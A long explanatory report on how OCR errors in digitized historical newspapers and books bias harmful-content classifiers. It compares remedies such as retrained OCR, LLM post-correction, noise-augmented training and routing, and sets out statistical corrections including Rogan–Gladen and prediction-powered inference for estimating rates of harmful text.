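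Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that the whole run would cost about $25,000 on rented computers, or 1.7 cents a scan, compared with $250,000 to $800,000 for the same amount of text from leading commercial models. These estimates suggest that sending only the non-English pieces to a commercial model would be a cheap way to help the smaller strata. It would cost roughly $6,000 to $19,000 if those pieces are about as long as the English ones. Hand-checking a few dozen pages in each language would show whether the money was well spent.

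Training an OCR model for one kind of print can almost close the accuracy gap between that print and others. READ-COOP's *German Fraktur 19th-20th century* describes a blackletter model that was trained on 442,121 words from the Austrian National Library's collection and has a character error rate of 1.1 percent on its test set. READ-COOP warns that the model will work less well in other languages, such as Swedish. OCR accuracy for German blackletter newspapers could therefore catch up with that for roman type, while Swedish newspapers in the same typeface fall further behind.

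Such figures may not hold for another library's books, even in the same language and period. Levchenko tried a ready-made model for 18th-century Russian print whose developers reported a CER of 2.4 percent on their own data. Its CER was 26.9 percent on 100 of Levchenko's pages. A model that Levchenko trained on 495 pages from the same collection had a CER of 1.8 percent on pages held back from training. The main drawback of this remedy is probably that experts have to transcribe a few hundred pages for each collection.

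A broader model can spread that work across many languages. *CHURRO* trained one small model on historical pages in 46 groups of languages, and it scored 82.3 percent on print and 70.1 percent on handwriting, higher than every other system in the test. The training helped with Finnish and Japanese print far more than with Spanish, which the model already read well. This narrowed the gaps between those languages, but not the gap for printed Chinese. For most of the rare scripts in *GlotOCR Bench*, no current model reads well enough for rereading to help.

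### Correcting the existing text

Post-OCR correction uses a language model to remove misreadings from the existing OCR text, so a library doesn't have to find, store or process millions of images again. How well this works seems to depend heavily on the language.

*OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* tested seven models on 200 passages from 18th-century English books and 200 from Finnish blackletter newspapers. The table shows how much four of the models reduced the CER. A minus sign means the text got worse.

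| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |

All six open models added errors to the Finnish text. GPT-4o improved it a little, but the researchers considered it too expensive for millions of pages. Before correction, the average character error rate was about 7 percent in the English collection and 9 percent in the Finnish one. Applying GPT-4o's average gains to these figures gives roughly 3 and 8 percent, so even the best model would widen the gap between the two collections from 2 percentage points to 5.

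GPT-4o did reduce the Finnish word error rate by a third, which would help a word list. The result also depends on the researchers' decision to count the old Finnish w and the modern v as the same letter. Without that rule, GPT-4o's 11.9 percent improvement becomes a 10.1 percent deterioration, because the model modernizes spelling as it corrects. These models date from 2024, and none of the open ones officially supported Finnish, so newer models may do better.

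The strongest case for correction comes from a 2026 competition. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, compared systems from four teams on 740 passages in English, French and German. They scored them with

cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

where H is the number of characters that match the correct text and the other letters have the same meaning as in the CER. Unlike the CER, this rate cannot exceed 100 percent, however much text a model adds.

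| Test text | Before correction | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| German blackletter books, no added noise | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| German blackletter books, light added noise | 2.40% | 0.54% |
| German blackletter books, heavier added noise | 5.46% | 0.82% |
| German newspaper extracts | 2.96% | 0.58% |
| English newspaper extracts | 1.70% | 0.49% |
| French newspaper extracts | 1.69% | 0.44% |

Here correction did narrow the gaps. The difference between the cleanest and noisiest German books fell from 5.1 points to 0.5, and German newspapers nearly caught up with English and French ones. The winning team, from the National Library of France and Mistral, had first trained its model on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents. Few languages have that much old digitized text, so a Finnish or Yiddish version might not work as well.

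The competition also left out the worst text, as Ehrmann and colleagues removed every passage with a CER above 15 percent. A Finnish or English page above that limit can be close to unreadable. In the Finnish and English study, a line from a page with a CER of 19 percent begins "bke up at Sx in the Mo.r aig". A corrector can guess that this says something about six in the morning, but restoring an insult missing from such a line would be pure guesswork.

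Weaker systems did much less. One that received instructions but no special training improved far more French passages than it harmed, yet raised the overall French error rate from 1.76 to 1.85 percent. It must have damaged some passages badly enough to outweigh small gains elsewhere. Ehrmann and colleagues found that unnecessary changes were most likely in text that was already fairly clean. They also ignored punctuation when scoring, so a system could delete the quotation marks around a slur without losing points.

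Other results are just as divided. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports drastic reductions in errors on historical newspapers, with a character error rate as low as 1.53 percent, but also reports that smaller models tended to add text. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, correction brought no consistent improvement, and a model changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". For 18th-century Russian, Levchenko found that correcting the text without the image consistently made it worse. Giving the model the image as well was no better than having the same model transcribe the page from scratch, apparently because it reread the page instead of correcting the text.

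Across these studies, correction works best where a model handles the period's language well and the text is only moderately damaged. Texts in the scripts, languages and periods that most need help rarely meet both conditions.

### Whether the standard scores understate the gain

Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, argue that CER and WER make correction look less useful than it is. They trained small language models to turn Tesseract's output into clean text, using volunteers' transcriptions of letters from the American labour leader Samuel Gompers. They tested the models on 1,000 other letters.

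A model trained on 10,000 machine transcriptions made Tesseract's output worse by the usual measure, raising the average character error rate from 20.1 to 30.3 percent. But the model's median precision was 92.6 percent, meaning that nearly all the words it wrote were in the original letter. The best of these small models raised precision by more than 30 percent over Tesseract. Software also recognized names better in the corrected text, and the best results came from a model in a family whose error rates were all above 80 percent.

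Backer and Hyman prefer precision because historians expect gaps in their sources but cannot tolerate fabrication. A safety classifier also needs recall. Precision does not fall when a model drops a word it cannot read, and if that word is the only insult in a letter, the classifier will miss the harm. Their wider argument is persuasive, since the name results show that a lower CER can accompany worse performance on a particular task. But the letters are all in English, so the study cannot show whether correction helps other languages equally.

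### Training the classifier on noisy text

A developer can also leave the text alone and teach the classifier to tolerate misreadings. This takes clean passages with harm labels, and pages from the same stratum in both OCR and keyed form. The developer lines up the two forms of each page, counts how often OCR turned each letter into another, dropped it or added a space, and then damages the labelled passages at the same rates. The classifier trains on both versions:

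training loss = loss(clean passage, label) + λ × loss(damaged passage, label)

The label is the same in both terms, and a larger λ makes the classifier pay more attention to damaged text.

Realistic noise comes in clusters, as on a stained page. In *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) added errors to artificial text with a Markov process, in which each step depends on the one before, so the errors can cluster too. Models trained on this text became significantly better at correcting real OCR errors. The winning team in the 2026 competition used a similar method, with error rates measured on the competition's own texts. Both studies trained correctors. The method should also work for classifiers, but neither study tested that.

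Retraining on damaged text takes little computing, because damaging text is fast and the classifier can be small. The labelled text and paired pages are the main expense, but useful amounts already exist for English, French and German. A classifier trained only on English newspaper noise would learn that "flave" may mean "slave" but nothing about the letters that OCR confuses in Arabic, so it would improve on English but not on Arabic.

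Retraining can also cause false alarms. If noise destroys the only slur in a passage and the label stays "harmful", the classifier may learn to treat garbled strings as signs of harm and flag harmless text, such as grocery advertisements from worn microfilm. Although training cannot recover the lost slur, the developer can reduce false alarms by adding equally damaged harmless passages from the same stratum, so that garbling alone does not predict the label.

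Some apparent noise should stay in the text. Borenstein's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2024), distinguishes OCR errors from dialect and historical wording, which carry information about the people who wrote them. Standardizing such language can suppress real differences between groups. In a Black newspaper, for example, a corrector cannot easily tell a misread word from a dialect spelling. Adapting the classifier avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

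### Classifying the page image

A classifier that reads the page image does not depend on OCR text, so OCR errors cannot reach it. Borenstein devotes a chapter to a language model trained first on images of historical documents and then on tasks that require understanding the text. This model starts from the document itself, whereas PIXEL renders existing text as images.

In the best case, classifying page images directly would help the noisiest strata most, since they lose the most to OCR. A faintly printed insult that OCR turned into nonsense might still be recognizable from its shape. But the classifier has to learn each script and typeface from labelled images, and archives have few of them. A vision-language model would probably fail on the same scripts it cannot transcribe.

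Labels from the image suit a researcher who wants to know how much hatred a newspaper printed. They are less useful to a developer filtering training data, because the language model will learn from the text file. If OCR has turned a slur into random letters, the image classifier will flag a passage whose text may no longer teach a model anything harmful.

### Cutoffs and routing

The easiest response to bad text is to discard it, as Dell Research Harvard did with illegible newspaper blocks. This can be sensible for training data, since garbled text is of little use to a language model and may contain harmful content that the classifier cannot detect.

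However, a single cutoff can remove whole categories of text. Going by the averages in the Europeana test, a rule that kept only pages with at least 80 percent correct words would discard the typical blackletter page and nearly all of the Yiddish. If the developer estimated quality with a modern dictionary, the rule would also discard clean text in old Finnish. Separate cutoffs for each language and period would preserve the balance of the collection, but only by keeping more error-filled text from the categories that were digitized less accurately.

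Cutoffs can also make a classifier look better than it is. If half of the harmful Yiddish articles are too garbled to classify and the developer deletes them, the share of remaining harmful articles that the classifier catches will rise, even though it catches no more of them than before.

Routing keeps the bad text and sends it to a stronger model or a person. The winning competition team used routing during correction, sending a document to a larger model if the first model's correction changed more than 15 percent of its characters. A second model also checked the output for invented or omitted text and triggered up to three new attempts, which reduced the share of suspicious corrections from 42 to 6 percent. That share includes only corrections the checking model flagged, so fluent inventions may remain. A garbled document that the first model left almost unchanged would also not reach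 the larger model.

Llama checks only the texts that Celadon scores high, so it would miss a hateful article that Celadon scored low because of OCR errors. Routing by text quality instead would send that article to Llama regardless of its score. If a tenth of the texts were garbled enough to route, the two models together would need about an eighth of the time Llama would take to score everything, at the speeds Arnett and colleagues report.

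The second reader should have the page image. A stronger model that receives only the OCR text may guess better, but it cannot read a word that is missing from that text. People who know the language read damaged pages most reliably, but at a minute per passage, one person would need 167 hours for 10,000 passages. Quality estimates make the same mistakes when used for routing as for cutoffs, such as rejecting correct old spelling, but a routing mistake wastes some money, while a cutoff loses the text.

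### A test for every remedy

None of these studies counted how many harmful texts a classifier missed, or how many harmless ones it flagged, before and after the remedy. A developer can make these counts by having people read and label page images from each stratum. The sample and the classifier's threshold should stay the same throughout. Pages that a cutoff removes should also stay in the count, with the harmful ones recorded as missed. Otherwise, removing harmful pages would reduce the number of misses without the classifier detecting any more of them.

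The invented results below are for a correction program and a collection with nine times as many English articles as Finnish ones. Five percent of the articles in each language are harmful.

| | Harmful missed, before | Harmful missed, after | Harmless flagged, before | Harmless flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Finnish | 50% | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| Whole collection | 32% | 23.5% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

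Both averages improve, while both Finnish error rates get worse. The gap in missed harm grows from 20 points to 35.

Because the same articles appear before and after, the developer can count the changes directly. If the classifier newly catches g of n harmful articles and newly misses l, then

change in sensitivity = (g − l) / n

with a margin of error of about 2√(g + l) / n. With 100 harmful Finnish articles, of which 10 are newly caught and 15 newly missed, sensitivity falls by 5 points, give or take 10. The true effect could be a small gain. Four times as many articles with the same proportions would reduce the margin to 5 points, which is still barely enough.

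A developer can use different remedies for different texts. If a larger sample confirmed the results in the table, it would make sense to correct the English text, leave the Finnish text uncorrected, and spend the remaining money on reading the Finnish pages again.

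## Correcting the measured rate of harmful text

Even with better text and better training, a classifier will miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones. A developer who filters training data has to accept some of these mistakes, but a researcher who only wants to know what share of a newspaper is harmful can often correct for them by hand-labelling a sample to see how often the classifier is wrong.

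### Equal and unequal errors

Misclassification is nondifferential if the classifier has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every stratum, and it then makes real differences between strata look smaller. It is differential if either rate varies between strata, which can make the measured rates of harmful text differ even when the true rates are the same.

Suppose 5 percent of one newspaper and 10 percent of another are harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent on both. It flags 5.9 percent of the first and 9.8 percent of the second. The true gap of 5 points looks like 3.9, but the comparison still points the right way. In general, with equal errors,

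measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

No such rule holds for differential errors. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 5.9 percent of articles in the clean stratum and 10.1 percent in the noisy one, although 5 percent were harmful in both.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) warn in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that errors can make effects look larger as well as smaller. Even equal errors can exaggerate an effect in a regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several factors at once.

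TeBlunthuis and colleagues give a real example of unequal errors, using 448,000 reader comments from news sites. Google's Perspective classifier agreed with human labels on 92 percent of the comments, but it wrongly flagged comments more often if they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. According to Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, while the human labels showed no such link. They also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Most reported how accurate the classifier was, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

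### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the formula behind the earlier two-stratum example, with p as the true share of harmful texts:

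flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Collecting the terms with p gives

flagged share − false positive rate = p × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

and dividing gives the correction:

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With each stratum's own error rates, the correction recovers the true 5 percent in both:

clean stratum: (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05

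noisy stratum: (0.101 − 0.08) / (0.50 − 0.08) = 0.05

A developer who tested the classifier on a mixture of the two strata would have only pooled error rates. If half of the test articles came from each stratum, the pooled sensitivity would be 65 percent and the pooled false positive rate 5 percent. The correction would then give

clean stratum: (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.015

noisy stratum: (0.101 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.085

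The noisy stratum now appears to be 8.5 percent harmful and the clean one 1.5 percent. The correction has widened a false gap from 4.2 points to 7. The mistake is easy to overlook because the two estimates average exactly 5 percent, the correct figure for the whole collection. Edwards and colleagues accept pooled rates only where there is reason to assume errors are nondifferential.

Sometimes the correction gives an impossible answer. If the developer applied the noisy stratum's error rates to the clean one, the estimate would be −5 percent. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the error rates and the flagged share are inconsistent. But a plausible estimate doesn't show that the rates are right, since 1.5 and 8.5 percent are both possible.

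Using error rates from another collection is risky for the same reason. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction needs unbiased accuracy estimates for the application at hand. TeBlunthuis and colleagues report that Perspective does much worse on news than on the social media comments it was built for. Celadon's published figures would not work either, because they measure agreement with Llama.

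### Why the corrected rate can be so uncertain

The correction divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. If both are 8 percent, the classifier flags 8 percent of any collection, however much harmful text it contains, so the flagged share can't be used to estimate the true rate. If the two rates are close but not equal, the division magnifies small errors. With a difference of 0.10, misjudging the false positive rate by one percentage point shifts the estimate by almost ten percentage points.

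Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for this uncertainty. In simpler notation, it is

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + s(1 − s)p²/m + e(1 − e)(1 − p)²/r] / (s − e)²

Here f is the flagged share of n classified articles, and p is the corrected rate. People labelled m harmful articles to measure the sensitivity s, and r harmless articles to measure the false positive rate e. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance.

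The table assumes 100,000 classified articles, a true rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 8 percent. People have labelled 50 harmful and 950 harmless articles.

| Sensitivity | Flagged share | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 5%, give or take 2.5 points |
| 50% | 10.1% | 5%, give or take 4.3 points |
| 28% | 9.0% | 5%, give or take 9 points |
| 18% | 8.5% | 5%, give or take 18 points |
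| 10% | 8.1% | 5%, give or take 87 points |

Running the classifier on more articles would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the false positive rate, which applies to the 95 percent of articles that are harmless.

A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Most of this uncertainty arose because the false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

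### Combining the classifier with a labelled sample

If the labelled articles are a random sample of the stratum, a researcher can estimate the rate of harmful text by counting the harmful articles. Finding 50 among 1,000 gives 5 percent, give or take 1.4 points. For the noisy stratum, this is much more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which uses the labels only to measure the classifier's error rates, not the share of articles that are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labels come from a balanced set, such as 500 harmful and 500 harmless articles. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to start with hand labels and use a classifier only if the labels are not enough to answer the question.

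Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources of information. The researcher calculates the flagged share of the unlabelled articles, measures on the labelled sample how far the flagged share is from the truth, and adds the difference. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this difference the "rectifier". A more general version, given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), lets the researcher decide how much to rely on the classifier. For a rate of harmful text, it becomes

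estimate = λ × A + (H − λ × B)

where A is the flagged share of the unlabelled articles, B is the flagged share of the labelled ones, and H is the share of labelled articles that people judged harmful. Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier.

In the noisy stratum, the classifier might flag 10.1 percent of the unlabelled articles and 10.6 percent of the labelled ones, while people judge 5.5 percent of the labelled ones harmful. With λ at 1, the estimated rate of harmful articles is 10.1 + (5.5 − 10.6) = 5.0 percent. This is lower than 5.5 percent because the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many flagged articles, and the method adjusts for that.

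The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is badly biased, but λ affects its precision. The next table gives the margins of error, in percentage points, for 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled articles in each stratum.

| Method | Clean stratum | Noisy stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the labels only | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
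| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The classifier reduces the labelling needed for a given precision by about half in the clean stratum, but by only about 9 percent in the noisy one, where OCR has done the most damage. In the noisy stratum, relying fully on the classifier is worse than ignoring it.

Prediction-powered inference needs a random labelled sample from each stratum. If the researcher pooled the two samples, both strata would receive the average correction of −3 points. The estimates would be 2.9 and 7.1 percent, and the false gap of 4.2 points would remain in full. Labelling only flagged articles would be no better, because the sample would exclude the harmful articles that the classifier missed.

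*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents a related method, design-based supervised learning, which allows the researcher to read some kinds of article more often than others. The researcher must set each article's chance of selection in advance, and no chance may be zero. Every article then gets an adjusted value:

adjusted value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the article's probability of harm, as predicted by a model that uses the classifier's output and is trained on other labelled articles. The article's chance of being selected for labelling is π. R is 1 if someone labelled the article and 0 otherwise, and Y is the label, with 1 for harmful. The average of the adjusted values estimates the rate of harm. The researcher can also use them as the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether harm increased over time.

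Concentrating the reading on flagged articles can make the estimated rate less precise when the text is noisy. Of 10,000 articles in the noisy stratum, the classifier flags 1,010 and passes 8,990, of which 250 are harmful. A researcher who read half of the flagged articles and 2 percent of the others would read about 685. These would include only about five of the missed harmful articles, and each would have to represent 50. The margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 685 articles chosen at random. A milder preference for flagged articles, reading 15 percent of them and 6 percent of the others, would reduce the margin to 1.4 points.

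Design-based supervised learning is not meant for classifying individual documents or for applying results to a population other than the one sampled. It also depends on accurate human labels.

The method that TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose, maximum likelihood adjustment, models the harm and the classifier's errors together. One part of the model gives the probability that an article is harmful, depending on factors such as its decade. The other gives the probability that the classifier flags it, depending on whether it is harmful and on factors such as text quality. For a labelled article, the model uses

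P(true label | decade) × P(classifier's label | true label, decade, text quality)

For an unlabelled article, it calculates this product once as if the article were harmful and once as if it were harmless, then adds the results. Software then finds the values that make all the observed labels most probable. This approach suits questions with several factors, such as whether hostile language increased after accounting for each newspaper's politics.

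TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with classifiers that were only 72 to 74 percent accurate. In one simulation, ignoring the classifier's errors reversed the estimated direction of an effect, and their method recovered the correct estimate. In the simulation most like a comparison of strata, a classifier measured the outcome, and its errors depended on another factor. Their method was the only correction that reliably approached the true value in that simulation, but it clearly beat using hand labels alone only when the dataset was large.

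The labelled sample must cover the conditions that affect the classifier's errors, and the model must account for them. A researcher who accounted for the decade but not for worn microfilm could still get a biased estimate. With few labels, the method can also give misleading margins of error, and the study offers little guidance on how many labels are enough.

None of these methods shows which documents are harmful. In the noisy stratum, a researcher could conclude that about 25 of the 899 unflagged articles are harmful without being able to identify any of them. A developer can use that figure to decide whether the filter is good enough, but not to remove the harmful articles it missed.

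### Why the labels must come from the page image

All of these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume for now that people make no errors, especially no systematic ones. Labels made from OCR text, like those used to train Celadon, violate that assumption.

Suppose OCR makes 20 of the 50 harmful articles in the noisy stratum unrecognizable, and the classifier catches 25 of the other 30. Annotators with only the OCR text would find 30 harmful articles and measure a sensitivity of 83 percent instead of 50. Because they would count the 20 erased articles as harmless, the false positive rate would come out at 7.8 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then give

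(0.101 − 0.078) / (0.833 − 0.078) = 0.03

Counting the labels would also give 3 percent, and so would prediction-powered inference. More labels would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. If OCR had erased just one harmful article in the clean stratum, the estimate there would be 4.9 percent, and the clean newspaper would seem more harmful than the noisy one.

The 3 percent figure is the share of the text file that a reader would recognize as harmful. Annotators need the page image to measure how much harmful text the newspaper printed.

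The researcher should also draw the sample from the page images. A sample of the OCR articles cannot include anything the software missed or left out, such as the illegible blocks that Dell Research Harvard excluded.

A search found no study comparing harm labels made from page images with labels made from OCR text. The effect of this choice for real newspapers is therefore unknown, and it probably varies with scan quality.

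### Pages that nobody digitized

Even perfect labels describe only the pages a library has scanned. Bode (2020), in *Why You Can’t Model Away Bias*, argues that literary historians must investigate how a dataset came about before looking for patterns in it, and that statistics cannot replace this work.

The blog Teach Me Tonight's *Romance and Quantitative Literary Studies* (2023) reprints one of Bode's examples. The literary scholar Ted Underwood found that women wrote about half of HathiTrust's English-language fiction titles from the late 19th century, but that their share fell to about 20 percent by 1970. To check whether academic libraries had bought fewer books by women, Underwood looked at four years of listings in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, which showed an even steeper fall.

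Bode objects that the magazine listed almost nothing from Mills and Boon, a leading publisher of romance novels, most of them by women. When Bode added romance at the level found in Australian data, the share of women stayed fairly flat from the 1940s to the 1960s. Bode does not claim that this happened, but argues that HathiTrust and the magazine could share a bias, and that comparing more samples cannot rule that out. The blog's author wonders whether the magazine listed the same novels under their North American publisher, Harlequin. That would weaken the example but not the general argument.

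Bode had also raised a version of this objection in a passage that Trettien quotes (*Bode 2017*). Bode notes that printed bibliographies and digitized collections derive from the same archive. A random sample from a bibliography is therefore not a random sample of everything published.

Kaspar Beelen and colleagues examine such gaps with a method they call an environmental scan. They introduced it in *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (2022), using an early set of British newspapers. In *Whose news?* (2025), Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues extended it to the British Newspaper Archive, which then had about 1,600 titles from 1780 to 1920.

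Their main source was *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a Victorian guide for advertisers that listed each newspaper's price, place and declared politics. They digitized the directories, matched the entries to the scanned newspapers, and compared the two groups year by year. Only about 20 percent of British titles had been scanned by 2021. Liberal newspapers were over-represented by roughly 10 percentage points, and Conservative ones by less. Politically neutral and independent newspapers were generally under-represented by around 5 points.

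Whether a collection counts as biased also depends on the standard of comparison. Radical newspapers made up about the same share of the archive as of the directories, so they were not under-represented by that standard. But few publishers printed radical newspapers, although these papers claimed to speak for the working-class majority. When Beelen and colleagues used standards that gave small groups more weight, the archive had too few radical newspapers.

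In the scan, Beelen and colleagues also listed the words that most distinguished each group of newspapers from the rest. OCR errors made up 42.5 percent of the Liberal list, compared with 1.5 percent of the Conservative list. They made up 38 percent of the list for newspapers costing a penny or less, compared with under 1 percent for more expensive ones. These percentages cover only distinctive words, so they are not error rates for the newspapers as a whole. But they suggest that OCR read Liberal and cheaper newspapers less accurately, perhaps because of poorer paper and ink. A safety classifier could therefore show a difference in hostility between Liberal and Conservative newspapers that is actually caused by print quality.

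Underwood, Kimutis and Witte respond to Bode in *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*. They made seven lists of fiction from HathiTrust, the longest with 210,305 volumes, and chose the books for each list differently. One list has equal numbers of male and female authors, and another has only frequently reprinted titles. They then tested an earlier finding that concrete words such as "hard" roughly doubled in frequency in 19th-century novels. The rise was nearly the same in all three lists they plotted, and it barely changed when they removed books that software had wrongly classed as adult fiction. They conclude that some trends are too durable to result purely from how libraries choose books.

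This is a good answer for a large change that affects all kinds of fiction. It is less convincing for a difference of a few points in the rate of harmful text, which may depend on the groups that are missing. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that HathiTrust has less than a quarter of the 20th-century fiction titles mentioned in *Publishers Weekly*. Different lists from one library can also share its OCR errors. If OCR misread the long s throughout, "savage" would appear to become more common around 1800 in every list.

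Misread pages still have images, so researchers can correct the measured rate by having people label a random sample of them, provided that each stratum is sampled separately. Unscanned pages have no chance of selection, so no calculation on the scanned pages alone can account for them. If a fifth of titles have been scanned, 5 percent of the text in them is harmful, and all titles are the same size, the rate for everything published could be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent.

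Researchers can narrow that range by assuming that missing newspapers resemble scanned ones of the same type. They would estimate the rate separately for Liberal, Conservative and other newspapers, then weight each rate by the group's share of the directories. Edwards and colleagues used a similar method in the HIV study, where 19 of 244 women had refused the test. Weighting the women who took it by four characteristics, including age and education, changed the estimate only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. But only 8 percent of the women had no test result, whereas about 80 percent of the British newspaper titles are missing. Beelen and colleagues say that their scan is meant to help researchers understand bias, not correct it.

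Researchers could also sample the printed newspapers directly. The British Newspaper Archive covers less than 20 percent of the newspapers held at the British Library, so many of the unscanned ones still exist on paper. A researcher could choose titles at random from the library's catalogue, photograph a few hundred pages, and have people label them. Bode's objection would then apply mainly to newspapers that the library never collected. The objection hardly applies to a developer filtering training data, because the developer needs to know only what is in the collection.
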